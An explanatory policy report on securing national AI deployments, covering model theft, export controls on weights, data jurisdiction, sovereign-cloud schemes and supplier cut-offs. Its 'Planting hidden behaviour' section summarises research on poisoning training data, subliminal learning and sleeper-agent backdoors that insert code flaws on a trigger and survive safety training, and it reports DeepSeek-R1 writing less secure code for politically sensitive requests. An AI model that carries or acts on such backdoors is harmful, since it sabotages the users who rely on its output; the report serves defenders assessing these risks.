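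Someone can copy a model using only the answers that any user receives, so confidential computing doesn't prevent this. This makes a reseller's role more sensitive than its lack of physical access suggests. A local partner that resells access knows who the customers are, while the developer may see only one large account. If the partner also hosts the model and keeps the logs, the developer may not see the queries at all.

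A partner can also learn how the developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the theft of techniques and design know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A partner whose engineers adapt a model alongside the developer's staff could learn some of this know-how without copying any files.

### Planting hidden behaviour

A partner that supplies training data, labels it or adapts a model to local needs can also change what the model does. Adapting a model in this way is called fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Putting harmful examples into training data is called **poisoning**. The aim is often to create a **backdoor**, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase. A model with a backdoor passes tests that don't include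 the trigger.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data to poison a model, which would make very large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on up to 260 billion tokens. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

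About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training text, the largest models would have needed over 5,000. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016 percent of the training text. Poisoning fine-tuning data produced the same pattern.

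The results have limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that any user would notice, and a subtler one, such as weakening the code written for one ministry, may need more examples. The largest model tested was also small compared with today's leading models, and later safety training might weaken a backdoor learned early on. An outside attacker would also have trouble getting the documents into the training data, though a partner that collects the data could do this easily.

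Checking a random sample of the documents is unlikely to reveal the poisoned ones. If a partner supplies 10 million documents in the national language and 250 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones. The foreign developer's staff may also be unable to read the language, in which case they depend on the partner to explain the documents.

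Harmful training data can look innocent. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that had been made to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. A national project could easily meet this condition, since a partner might use one copy of a model to generate training data for another.

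A backdoor can be hard to remove from a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how common backdoors are in real models.

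Detection has improved since then. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that searches a model for traces of a backdoor trigger, and had tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A month later, Thiergart and colleagues still considered the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They want developers to keep outside data separate until both software and people have checked it, but acknowledge that the software check is still an unsolved problem.

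Instead of inserting a backdoor, a partner that operates the model could replace it with a cheaper or altered version and tell the ministry it was the original. This is much easier to detect than a backdoor because the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, which attestation can check, subject to the weaknesses described above. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the fingerprint, so after each round someone has to test the new version and record who supplied the data.

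### Closed-weight, open-weight and partner-made models

The choice of model determines which of these dangers a reviewer has to deal with.

| | Closed-weight model from abroad | Open-weight model | Partner's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would theft of the weights harm the exporter? | Yes | No, anyone can download them | Usually not, though the partner may want secrecy |
| Who could plant hidden behaviour? | The developer, and anyone who fine-tunes it | The original developer, and anyone who modifies it later | The partner and its data suppliers |
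| Who can examine the weights? | Normally only the developer | Anyone | Only those whom the partner allows |
| Who can correct a fault? | The developer | Anyone with the skill and computing power | The partner |

Keeping the weights secret is a major concern only for closed-weight models. RAND's study excludes open-weight models because protecting one copy is pointless when the same file is on the internet. Requiring SL4 at a site that runs only open-weight models therefore wastes money, although the users' data there still needs protection.

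Integrity matters for all models. With an open-weight model, a ministry can check that its file matches the published one and have several independent teams test the model. But a match doesn't show whether the original developer planted hidden behavior.

The security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when told it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. About 27 percent of that code had serious security flaws, compared with about 19 percent when the request contained no politically sensitive words. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this deliberately and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but a ministry that installs the code faces the same problem whatever the cause.

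Some local partners build their own models, such as HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, which offers an Arabic model called ALLaM. Countries have good reason to want these models, because foreign ones often do poorly in local languages and dialects. This arrangement gives the host country the most control, but it also leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the model, because the partner chooses the data, trains the model and often writes the tests. If the partner won't share the weights and a description of the training data with an independent evaluator, a reviewer can judge the model only from its answers and won't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks to try. Limits on who may own a model supplier help a reviewer decide which suppliers to trust, but they don't provide evidence about the model itself.

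### The US export control on weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control specifically for model weights in January 2025, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The control was listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. BIS considered diversion an even greater risk for weights than for chips, because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

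Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the control applied to closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That much training takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, or 25 times what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies and partners.

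Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 18 favoured countries, so a state-owned company such as Qai would have had little chance of receiving the weights of a controlled American model. The presumption of denial did not apply to a US cloud company that wanted to hold the same weights at its own site in Qatar, although it might still have needed a licence. The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on US chips. Recipients in the favoured countries did not need a licence if they stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's security requirements.

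The rule had several gaps. It did not restrict customers who only sent queries to a model, so it would not have stopped distillation. It also exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption made sense, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download. But it also meant that each new Chinese open-weight model could exempt some American models from the rule.

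The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the text stayed in the regulations, and companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, according to Pillsbury. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows how well the control would have worked.

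In between, the government briefly went further than the abandoned rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic introduced newer versions of both in November.

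The directive was hard to reconcile with BIS's old advice on remote access. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that the advice also covered software that foreigners could use on a US server but not download. Customers use Claude in this way, receiving its answers but not its weights.

As of early December 2026, the control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so a developer installing a closed-weight model at a partner's site may not need the kind of licence that the 2025 rule would have required. The June directive suggests, however, that Washington can still restrict a particular model at short notice. The chips at the site may need a licence, and BIS could attach conditions about weights to it. Without such conditions, the developer may be the only one to review how well the partner would protect the weights.

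## Control of data, legal compulsion and the power to cut off service

The model's weights belong to its developer, but the questions that a ministry sends to the model belong to the host country. They may contain tax files, medical records or the draft of a law. Keeping the servers at home doesn't settle who controls this data. A reviewer needs four separate answers:

- **Location:** which country are the disks in?
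- **Access:** whose staff and software can read the data?
- **Keys:** who holds the encryption keys?
- **Jurisdiction:** whose courts and agencies can order someone to disclose it?

A cloud company may have to hand over French customers' files under an American court order even if it stores them all in France. If the company has only encrypted files and no key, it cannot hand over anything readable.

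### Following one query

Suppose a doctor in a Gulf health ministry asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's file. The chatbot uses an American closed-weight model, which runs on a local partner's servers in the country. An integrator maintains the chatbot, and an American cloud company keeps the backups in Ireland.

| Copy of the data | Where it is | Who can read it | Who could receive an order to disclose it |
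|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's file | The ministry's database | Ministry staff; the integrator's administrators | The ministry; the integrator |
| The prompt, with the file attached | Memory of the partner's server | The partner's administrators, unless confidential computing stops them | The partner |
| Logs of prompts and answers | The partner's disks; also the developer's, if it checks for misuse | The partner; perhaps the developer | The partner; perhaps the developer |
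| Fine-tuning data taken from the logs | Wherever someone cleans and labels it | The data handler and its staff | The data handler |
| The fine-tuned model | The partner's servers | Anyone who can query it may get fragments of the training text | The partner; the developer, if it has a copy |
| Backups | Ireland | The cloud company, if it holds the keys | The cloud company |

A prompt leaves the server's memory soon after the model answers, but the logs may last for months. The exporter and the host are more likely to argue about the logs than about any other copy, because a developer needs to see prompts to detect distillation or other misuse, while the ministry has good reason not to send patients' files to California. Deleting the logs doesn't remove the same text from backups or from a model already trained on it, so a contract should give a deletion date for each copy.

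### Who holds the keys

Cloud customers can usually let the provider manage their encryption keys or keep the keys themselves. In May 2026 a French parliamentary inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS about this under oath. According to the hearing's record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), AWS encrypts customers' data by default with keys that AWS manages. Microsoft lets customers be the only holders of their keys, but a customer that then loses its key also loses the data. Neither company's witness knew how many customers kept their own keys.

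Keeping the encryption key from the provider works well for a backup, which nobody needs to read until something goes wrong. It works less well for a chatbot, because the server has to decrypt each prompt. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, had told the same inquiry two weeks earlier that the provider can then access both the key and the data (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

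Microsoft says it can't hand over data if the customer holds the key and uses confidential computing. Strubel thinks confidential computing is not yet reliable or widely usable enough to replace trust in the provider. The attacks researchers demonstrated in autumn 2025 support his view, at least where the provider's own staff can open the servers.

### The CLOUD Act and other US powers

The **CLOUD Act** of March 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is abroad. It settled the question raised when Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails it kept in Dublin. The law covers American companies and can also cover a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, which might include a Gulf partner with an American office.

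Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale that the law doesn't allow bulk access. Investigators can get the contents of a customer's files only if a judge finds probable cause that the files contain evidence of a specific serious crime. The company can challenge the order, and she said Microsoft always does. She also pointed out that the European Union adopted a similar power in 2023 that lets an authority in one member state order a cloud company to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

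Intelligence collection worries host governments more. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a warrant for each target. Google's witness said that US law prevents the company from giving exact figures, so it publishes ranges such as 0 to 500. AWS said that it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and that this covered secret requests too. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, wondered how AWS could give an exact count when Google could give only ranges.

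### China's National Intelligence Law

China's **National Intelligence Law** of 2017 has fewer limits. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work and keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. The law doesn't require a judge to approve the request and gives a company no procedure for challenging it before complying.

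Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Neither point gives a reviewer much assurance, because outsiders wouldn't learn of a secret request in time to contest it. The law can matter even when the local partner isn't Chinese, for example if a Chinese company maintains the partner's network or the partner has staff and assets in China.

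Abuse is less likely under the American system, which has courts and appeals, than under the Chinese one, which gives a company little chance to refuse. However, Strubel advises against choosing infrastructure based on who is an ally today, because it will last 20 or 30 years. He suggests listing what each foreign state could do, whatever its present intentions, and deciding whether that is acceptable.

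### Gulf law and data embassies

A Gulf state can make demands on any company that operates there. Qatar's 2016 law on personal data lets the authorities set aside some of the law's protections for reasons such as national security. A Qatari ministry may see little danger in this, since the authorities are its own, but an American developer or a European bank that uses the same data centre will see more. Brookings notes that even close allies' legal powers don't always fit US interests.

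A **data embassy** is a site in one country where another country's law applies to the data. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important state databases there, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server room without Estonia's consent. Estonia wanted the copies to survive an attack or invasion at home.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would offer something similar on a commercial scale. A foreign government could have a data centre in Saudi Arabia governed by that government's own law. Under another arrangement, a cloud company in Saudi Arabia could serve foreign customers under the law of a designated foreign country. The Saudi authorities would help to enforce orders from that country's courts.

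Such an agreement may make it illegal for the host's police to seize a disk, but the host could still turn off the electricity, or withdraw from the agreement in a crisis, when the foreign government most needs its protection. The agreement also doesn't override other laws that apply to the operator. If an American company ran a French data embassy in Riyadh and could read the data, a US court could still order the company to disclose it.

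### What Microsoft could not guarantee

Among host countries, France has gone furthest in reviewing a foreign supplier. On 10 June 2025 a Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public customers. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that he could not guarantee that this data would never go to the US government. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the company's representatives said that "if we are compelled, we provide the data".

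Carniaux described a legal duty, not a known transfer. De Bilbao said in 2026 that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the previous three years. But when the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether Microsoft would have to hand over data once it had lost every appeal, de Bilbao didn't answer yes or no. AWS called the question hypothetical. Google said it complies with judges' orders.

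Those numbers should reassure a school, but they are weaker evidence for a defence or foreign ministry, because a foreign state might want the ministry's files rarely but very strongly.

### SecNumCloud and its ownership caps

France's approach is to keep its most sensitive data with companies that foreign states can't easily compel. SecNumCloud, ANSSI's qualification for cloud services, involves about 1,200 checks. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government tells state bodies to use qualified services for particularly sensitive data on commercial clouds, citing a 2021 circular and a law of May 2024.

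A SecNumCloud provider must have its headquarters in Europe, do its main administration and maintenance there, and limit foreign shareholdings. *Inside SecNumCloud 3.2*, by the French cloud company Scalingo, gives the caps as 24 percent for any one non-EU company and 39 percent for all of them together. One American company with a 25 percent stake would disqualify a provider, as would two with 20 percent each. All of these stakes are well below the 50 percent at which the US Affiliates Rule would apply.

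The caps allow foreign technology. Strubel said every SecNumCloud service relies on some non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or virtualisation software. The European company has to run it, and the foreign supplier must have no access to the data and no part in daily operations. He contrasted this with 5G networks, where he thinks the equipment supplier has to work on the live network, so the only safe course with some suppliers is to exclude them.

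#### S3NS and Bleu

Two French-run clouds use this model. The defence company Thales controls one of them, S3NS, which runs Google's technology. Google owns 5 percent of S3NS and has an observer's seat on the board, with no vote or veto. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that S3NS runs the data centres and has access to Google's source code. S3NS took five years to qualify, and ANSSI granted the qualification in December 2025 for three years.

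An update to S3NS goes through these steps:

1. Google puts the new software on a quarantine server.
2. Thales's engineers inspect and test it.
3. Thales alone decides whether and when to install it.

Strubel said S3NS checks Google's updates far more carefully than most French ministries and companies check Microsoft's, which install almost automatically. He also admitted that reading the code doesn't reveal every flaw, as Britain's Huawei inspectors knew well.

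Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud and office software, is a joint venture that Orange and Capgemini created in January 2024 and own equally, according to Orange Business. Microsoft has no stake in it, and Bleu's services are physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud. Bleu had not yet received SecNumCloud qualification in May 2026. It became generally available in October with several dozen services, according to *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026).

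### The European Commission's scores

The European Commission grades cloud services rather than simply passing or failing them. It built its Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender, launched in October 2025, to supply EU institutions over six years (European Commission, 2025). In April 2026 it awarded the €180 million contract to four providers. According to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), each bidder receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 and an overall score from 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain, and data and AI.

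The Brussels Times' *Cloud sovereignty in focus as EU firms face new procurement standards* (2026) reports the levels that the winners reached:

| Level | Meaning | Winners at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-2, the minimum | EU law applies, and customers need no extra technical protection for their data | Proximus with S3NS |
| SEAL-3 | Technological autonomy | Scaleway; StackIT; Post Telecom with OVHcloud and CleverCloud |
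| SEAL-4 | Full sovereignty, with an EU supply chain from chips to software | None |

ANSSI has approved S3NS as a defence against foreign law, yet S3NS's consortium got the lowest level of the four, evidently because the two schemes emphasise different dangers. SecNumCloud mainly tests who runs the service and who can compel them, while SEAL-3 also depends on whether foreign suppliers could disrupt the service. ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement* describes services at SEAL-3 as "immune" from such disruption, which seems too strong for any provider whose servers contain American or Asian chips.

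Strubel finds scores useful for measuring dependence but objects to using them to assess exposure to foreign legal orders, because a provider is either exposed or it isn't, and a good average score can hide the exposure. The Commission's minimum levels partly meet this objection, because a bidder that falls below a minimum can't make up for it with points elsewhere. But they help only if the minimum is strict enough, and SEAL-2 requires compliance with EU law, which doesn't make a provider immune from American law.

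The Commission has promised a revised framework. It also wants to put four assurance levels into law through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. The act was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reported that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud in Sensitive Government* (2026) claims that no US provider could legally meet the new standards. By contrast, Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect the proposal to mostly preserve the status quo in their report for the group Open Future, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026). They object, among other things, to a legal threshold tied to "the preservation of public order", which would exclude some public-sector activities.

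### When a supplier suspends service

A supplier that never reads a customer's data may still be able to stop the customer from using it. SKEMA Publika (2026), a French business school's think tank, argues that customers also depend on whoever administers, updates or can interrupt their systems. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, including some in airports and hospitals. That was an accident, but someone with the same access could do it deliberately.

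The best-known case of alleged suspension involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied ever suspending its services to the court, and de Bilbao repeated the denial under oath in 2026.

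Both versions could be true, since the court could have kept its service while one official lost his account. Microsoft has acknowledged being in contact with the court during the process that led to his disconnection, but it is still unclear from the public statements who made the final decision. A host government can take only limited comfort from the possibility that the court kept its service, because losing one minister's account at the wrong moment could be serious.

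Google was more direct about another sanctioned official, the French judge Nicolas Guillou. Its witness confirmed to Latombe that Guillou would be unable to open a Gmail account, even for private use. American sanctions determine which American services he can use, even though he lives under European law.

De Bilbao argued that a general shutdown in Europe was extremely unlikely because it would be "suicidal" for Microsoft, which is greatly expanding its European data centres. This is a good argument that Microsoft would not want a shutdown, but a weaker one that Washington would not order it. The June 2026 directive on two of Anthropic's models, for example, led the company to cut off customers even in friendly countries.

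Suppliers have responded to these fears in several ways. AWS opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, with European staff and a copy of the source code, and promises twelve months' notice before ending any of its services. Google says it would give customers its code if it had to interrupt its ordinary cloud service, though few customers have the engineers to use it. Google and Microsoft also sell systems that run without any connection to the company. These disconnected systems offer the most convincing protection, because they work even if a government forbids the supplier to keep its promises.

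### When a host seizes the site

The host can also deny access by sending police to the data centre, nationalising the operating company, or refusing to let equipment leave. Latombe asked AWS whether its contracts provided for nationalising the buildings and infrastructure of its European cloud, so the idea of nationalisation isn't confined to unstable countries.

A seizure gives the host the chips, which will keep working for years. The supplier's earlier preparations determine what else the host gets. An open-weight model will keep running, but a closed-weight model under confidential computing may stop at the next restart because the developer can refuse to send the key. Customers lose access to data stored on the site unless they have a copy elsewhere, even if the host can't read the disks.

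Either side can gain from a threat without carrying it out. A host that wants a better price or a looser condition can delay permits, and the supplier's government can hold back the next shipment of chips. A threat is believable only if carrying it out would hurt the side making it less than the other side. The supplier's government loses leverage as the chips arrive, and the host gains leverage as customers in other countries come to rely on the site.

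A threat to cut off service is also weaker when the customer has a realistic alternative provider. The Assemblée nationale (2026) heard that France's Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical data that had used Microsoft's cloud, chose the French provider Scaleway in 2026. Switching providers takes a long time, so the option helps more in negotiations than in an emergency.

### Whether local ownership settles the problem

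Governments often present a locally owned data centre as sovereign AI. Local ownership removes the foreign company that a foreign court could most easily order to disclose data, provided the partner has no significant business in that court's country. It also means nobody abroad can simply shut down the building. The table gives rough estimates of what would happen to such a site if its foreign suppliers stopped all cooperation.

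| What comes from abroad | Effect of losing it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight model on the developer's servers | The service stops | At once |
| Closed-weight model on local servers, with the developer's key | The model may not restart | Hours to months |
| Open-weight model on local servers | The model keeps running but falls behind newer ones | Months to years |
| Software and firmware updates | Newly discovered flaws stay open | Days to months |
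| Spare parts and new chips | Capacity shrinks as machines fail | Months to years |

Experts disagree most about updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if there is a problem with updates. Microsoft's technology director in France, Philippe Limantour, thinks the risk would take a year or more to become serious, because other defences can block attacks on unpatched flaws. Strubel thinks security would deteriorate quickly. About 50,000 software vulnerabilities become public every year, and attackers exploit some of them on the day of publication. Strubel also said nobody has a solution to a general loss of American or Chinese technology.

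They may be describing different systems. A ministry's chatbot on an isolated network could probably run for a year without updates, because few attackers can reach it. A public website running the same software without updates could be compromised within days. Isolation is therefore worth more to a host than local ownership alone, though it also prevents the developer from watching for misuse.

Local ownership also gives the partner more power. Strubel said that SecNumCloud relies on the cloud operator to protect data from third parties and does not protect data from the operator. A host that replaces Microsoft with a domestic company gets a local administrator who may be less skilled or closer to a particular minister. The host's trust in that company does not resolve the exporter's doubts about it.

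A host can find out much of this before it depends on the system. It can disconnect the site from every foreign supplier for a week, restart the machines, and see which services come back.

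## What counts as an unacceptable risk

A test disconnection shows a host how much it depends on its suppliers, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Several laws set standards for that decision, and they differ in how much evidence officials need, which side has to provide it, and whether a rejected company can appeal. Of the US standards, only export control applies directly to a partner's data centre in Doha or Kuala Lumpur. The others govern purchases of US businesses and technology used in the United States, but a reviewer can borrow their methods.

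### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States assesses the threat, vulnerability and consequences of a foreign purchase. The threat is the buyer's intent and ability to do harm. The vulnerability is how far the nature of the US business exposes national security to harm. The consequences are what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability.

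Separating these questions keeps a reviewer from judging a partner on reputation alone. A firm with close ties to a hostile army is a serious threat, but it has little to exploit if it only supplies the data centre's office furniture. An operator from a friendly country may have no bad intent and still leave its server controls open to intruders. The consequences depend on what the site holds, which could be a secret frontier model or a tourist-information chatbot.

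Location can also create a vulnerability. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon close to a US Navy training area. President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, although the same turbines would probably not have raised security concerns elsewhere.

To block a purchase, the President needs "credible evidence" that the buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security. The President must also find that other laws don't give enough protection. The word "might" makes this a low bar, since nobody has to show that the buyer has done or plans to do anything wrong. Ralls sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. But the law bars courts from reviewing the President's finding itself.

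### "Undue" and "unacceptable" risk

A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block deals in information and communications technology if the supplier has certain ties to a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The deal must also pose an "undue" risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an "unacceptable" risk to national security or the safety of Americans. The order doesn't define "undue" or "unacceptable", and the regulations only refer back to the order. In practice, officials consider how severe and how likely the harm is and whether placing conditions on the deal could reduce it.

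Ownership is only one of the ties that can qualify a company. Being subject to an adversary's jurisdiction is enough, so a firm in Moscow is covered even if it has no state shareholder.

Commerce used this power in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus programs have deep access to a computer and receive frequent updates, so their maker has some of the same opportunities as a data centre's administrator. Commerce concluded that the Russian government could exploit this access and that no conditions would adequately address the risk. Kaspersky had offered to let a third party verify its products and complained that the decision rested on theoretical concerns. Britain had relied on similar inspections of Huawei's products for about a decade.

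### Presumptions in export licensing

Under a **presumption of denial**, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects to refuse a licence unless the exporter gives it a good reason not to, whereas under **case-by-case review** it starts with no stated preference. This makes a large difference in practice because an exporter can rarely prove that a customer will never misuse a chip.

For sales to China and Macau, the choice between the two depends partly on the chip. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review of chips exported from the United States if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but its B200 does not.

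Case-by-case review can be strict or lenient depending on who does it. In November 2026, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on AI chip shipments to China that the Commerce Department had approved. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the approvals cast doubt on the national security reviews, according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026). A partner can learn little from a published standard unless the government also publishes what it approves.

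The exporter usually submits the application, so the foreign partner has little part in the process. It may never learn what officials suspected about it.

#### How Megaspeed came to be listed

BIS can also add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. In late November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

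BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not state that any diversion had happened, and the same evidence might not have been enough to convict anyone. Even so, exporters now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything covered by US export rules, including spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

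The seven listings also show how much work the suspended Affiliates Rule would save, since without it BIS has to name each affiliate.

Representatives of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, make these decisions. They can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can block a removal.

### Europe's criteria for high-risk suppliers

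European governments face the reverse case, in which the host reviews a foreign supplier. In 2020 the EU's member states and the European Commission agreed on a set of recommended measures for 5G security, known as the 5G toolbox. It advises governments to restrict high-risk suppliers and to judge them partly on non-technical criteria, which concern how likely a foreign state is to interfere with the supplier:

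- whether the supplier has strong links to the government of a non-EU country
- whether that country's laws lack democratic checks, or it has no security or data-protection agreement with the EU
- who owns the supplier
- whether the country can put pressure on the supplier in other ways, for example through the place where it makes its equipment

A supplier can score badly on all of these criteria even if its products have no known flaws, and better engineering would not improve its score, because the criteria concern power over the company. By contrast, British inspectors of Huawei's products could find bad code but could not assess what Beijing might order the company to do.

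The toolbox is only a recommendation. In June 2023 the Commission concluded that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, but only ten of the 27 member states had restricted or excluded such suppliers by then. Companies can challenge a national decision in court. Huawei challenged its 2020 exclusion from Sweden's 5G networks, but lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2022.

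In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new version of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make this approach binding. The proposal covers 18 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure such as cloud services and data centres, so it could apply to suppliers of a national AI system. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components made by suppliers that the EU designates as high-risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree on the text before it becomes law. Until then, each government decides how far to follow the toolbox.

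### Proof, decisions and appeals

| Standard | Who has to show what | Who decides | What a rejected company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-investment review | The government needs credible evidence that the buyer might do harm | The committee can approve or set conditions; only the President can block | Challenge the procedure in court, but not the President's finding |
| Technology supply-chain rules | Commerce makes an initial finding of undue or unacceptable risk; the company has 30 days to answer | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other agencies | Sue in federal court |
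| Export licence with a presumption of denial | The exporter has to overcome the presumption | BIS, with the Defense, State and Energy departments | Appeal within the Commerce Department; courts have almost no role |
| Export licence, case by case | The exporter supplies the facts; neither result is presumed | As above | As above |
| Entity List | The government needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts | A committee of the same departments, sometimes with the Treasury | Ask the committee to remove it |
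| EU 5G toolbox | The government assesses the supplier's exposure to a foreign state | Each member state | Go to the national courts |

None of these standards requires proof of past misuse, which would be hard to get. They differ in what happens when evidence is incomplete. If officials can't find out who controls a company, foreign-investment law gives the President no clear basis for blocking its purchase, while an export licence application under a presumption of denial fails by default. Anyone reviewing a local partner needs to decide in advance whether to approve or reject it if the facts remain unknown. For a partner that will hold administrator accounts, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the partner, which has the shareholder agreements and customer lists that the reviewer lacks.

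### The approval test of the American AI Exports Program

The programme applies a different kind of standard. It promotes exports, so the Secretary of Commerce asks whether a package is in the US national interest, and security is only part of the answer. Under the April 2026 call for proposals, the International Trade Administration lists four considerations:

1. compliance with the programme's requirements
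2. the potential to advance the policy goals of the executive order that created the programme, which include reducing dependence on adversaries' AI
3. national security, including export controls, end uses, end users and cybersecurity
4. the design of the package's cybersecurity and its alignment with American or comparable standards

There is no fixed scoring formula. The weight of each consideration can change with the proposal and the target market, and none is necessarily decisive. Applicants aren't competing for places, because there is no limit on the number of packages. An unsuccessful applicant may submit a revised proposal explaining what has changed, but the notice provides no appeal.

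This flexibility suits packages as different as a data centre and a software subscription, but it makes decisions hard to predict or check. Two officials could agree on every fact in a proposal and reach opposite conclusions because one gave more weight to market share. In principle, strong commercial promise could outweigh weak security.

The notice's main fixed limit is its ban on members, subcontractors and local partners that are based or majority-owned in a country of concern. Applicants must disclose hardware-layer products from country-of-concern companies, but the notice doesn't ban those products outright. A Chinese manufacturer might therefore be able to sell cooling units for a project that it couldn't join as a subcontractor. The notice doesn't explain how to distinguish a supplier from a subcontractor.

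#### Partners without names

The ban covers local partners outside the consortium, but applicants generally don't have to name them, so Commerce can hardly check who owns them. The required package description covers the two largest outside providers in some layers, but it would probably omit a small integrator with administrator accounts at a health ministry.

A practical reason for the gap is that a standing consortium applies before it has a buyer and may not know who will do the local work. Applicants also don't have to identify the end user yet. Approval at this stage is therefore mostly a judgment about the American companies.

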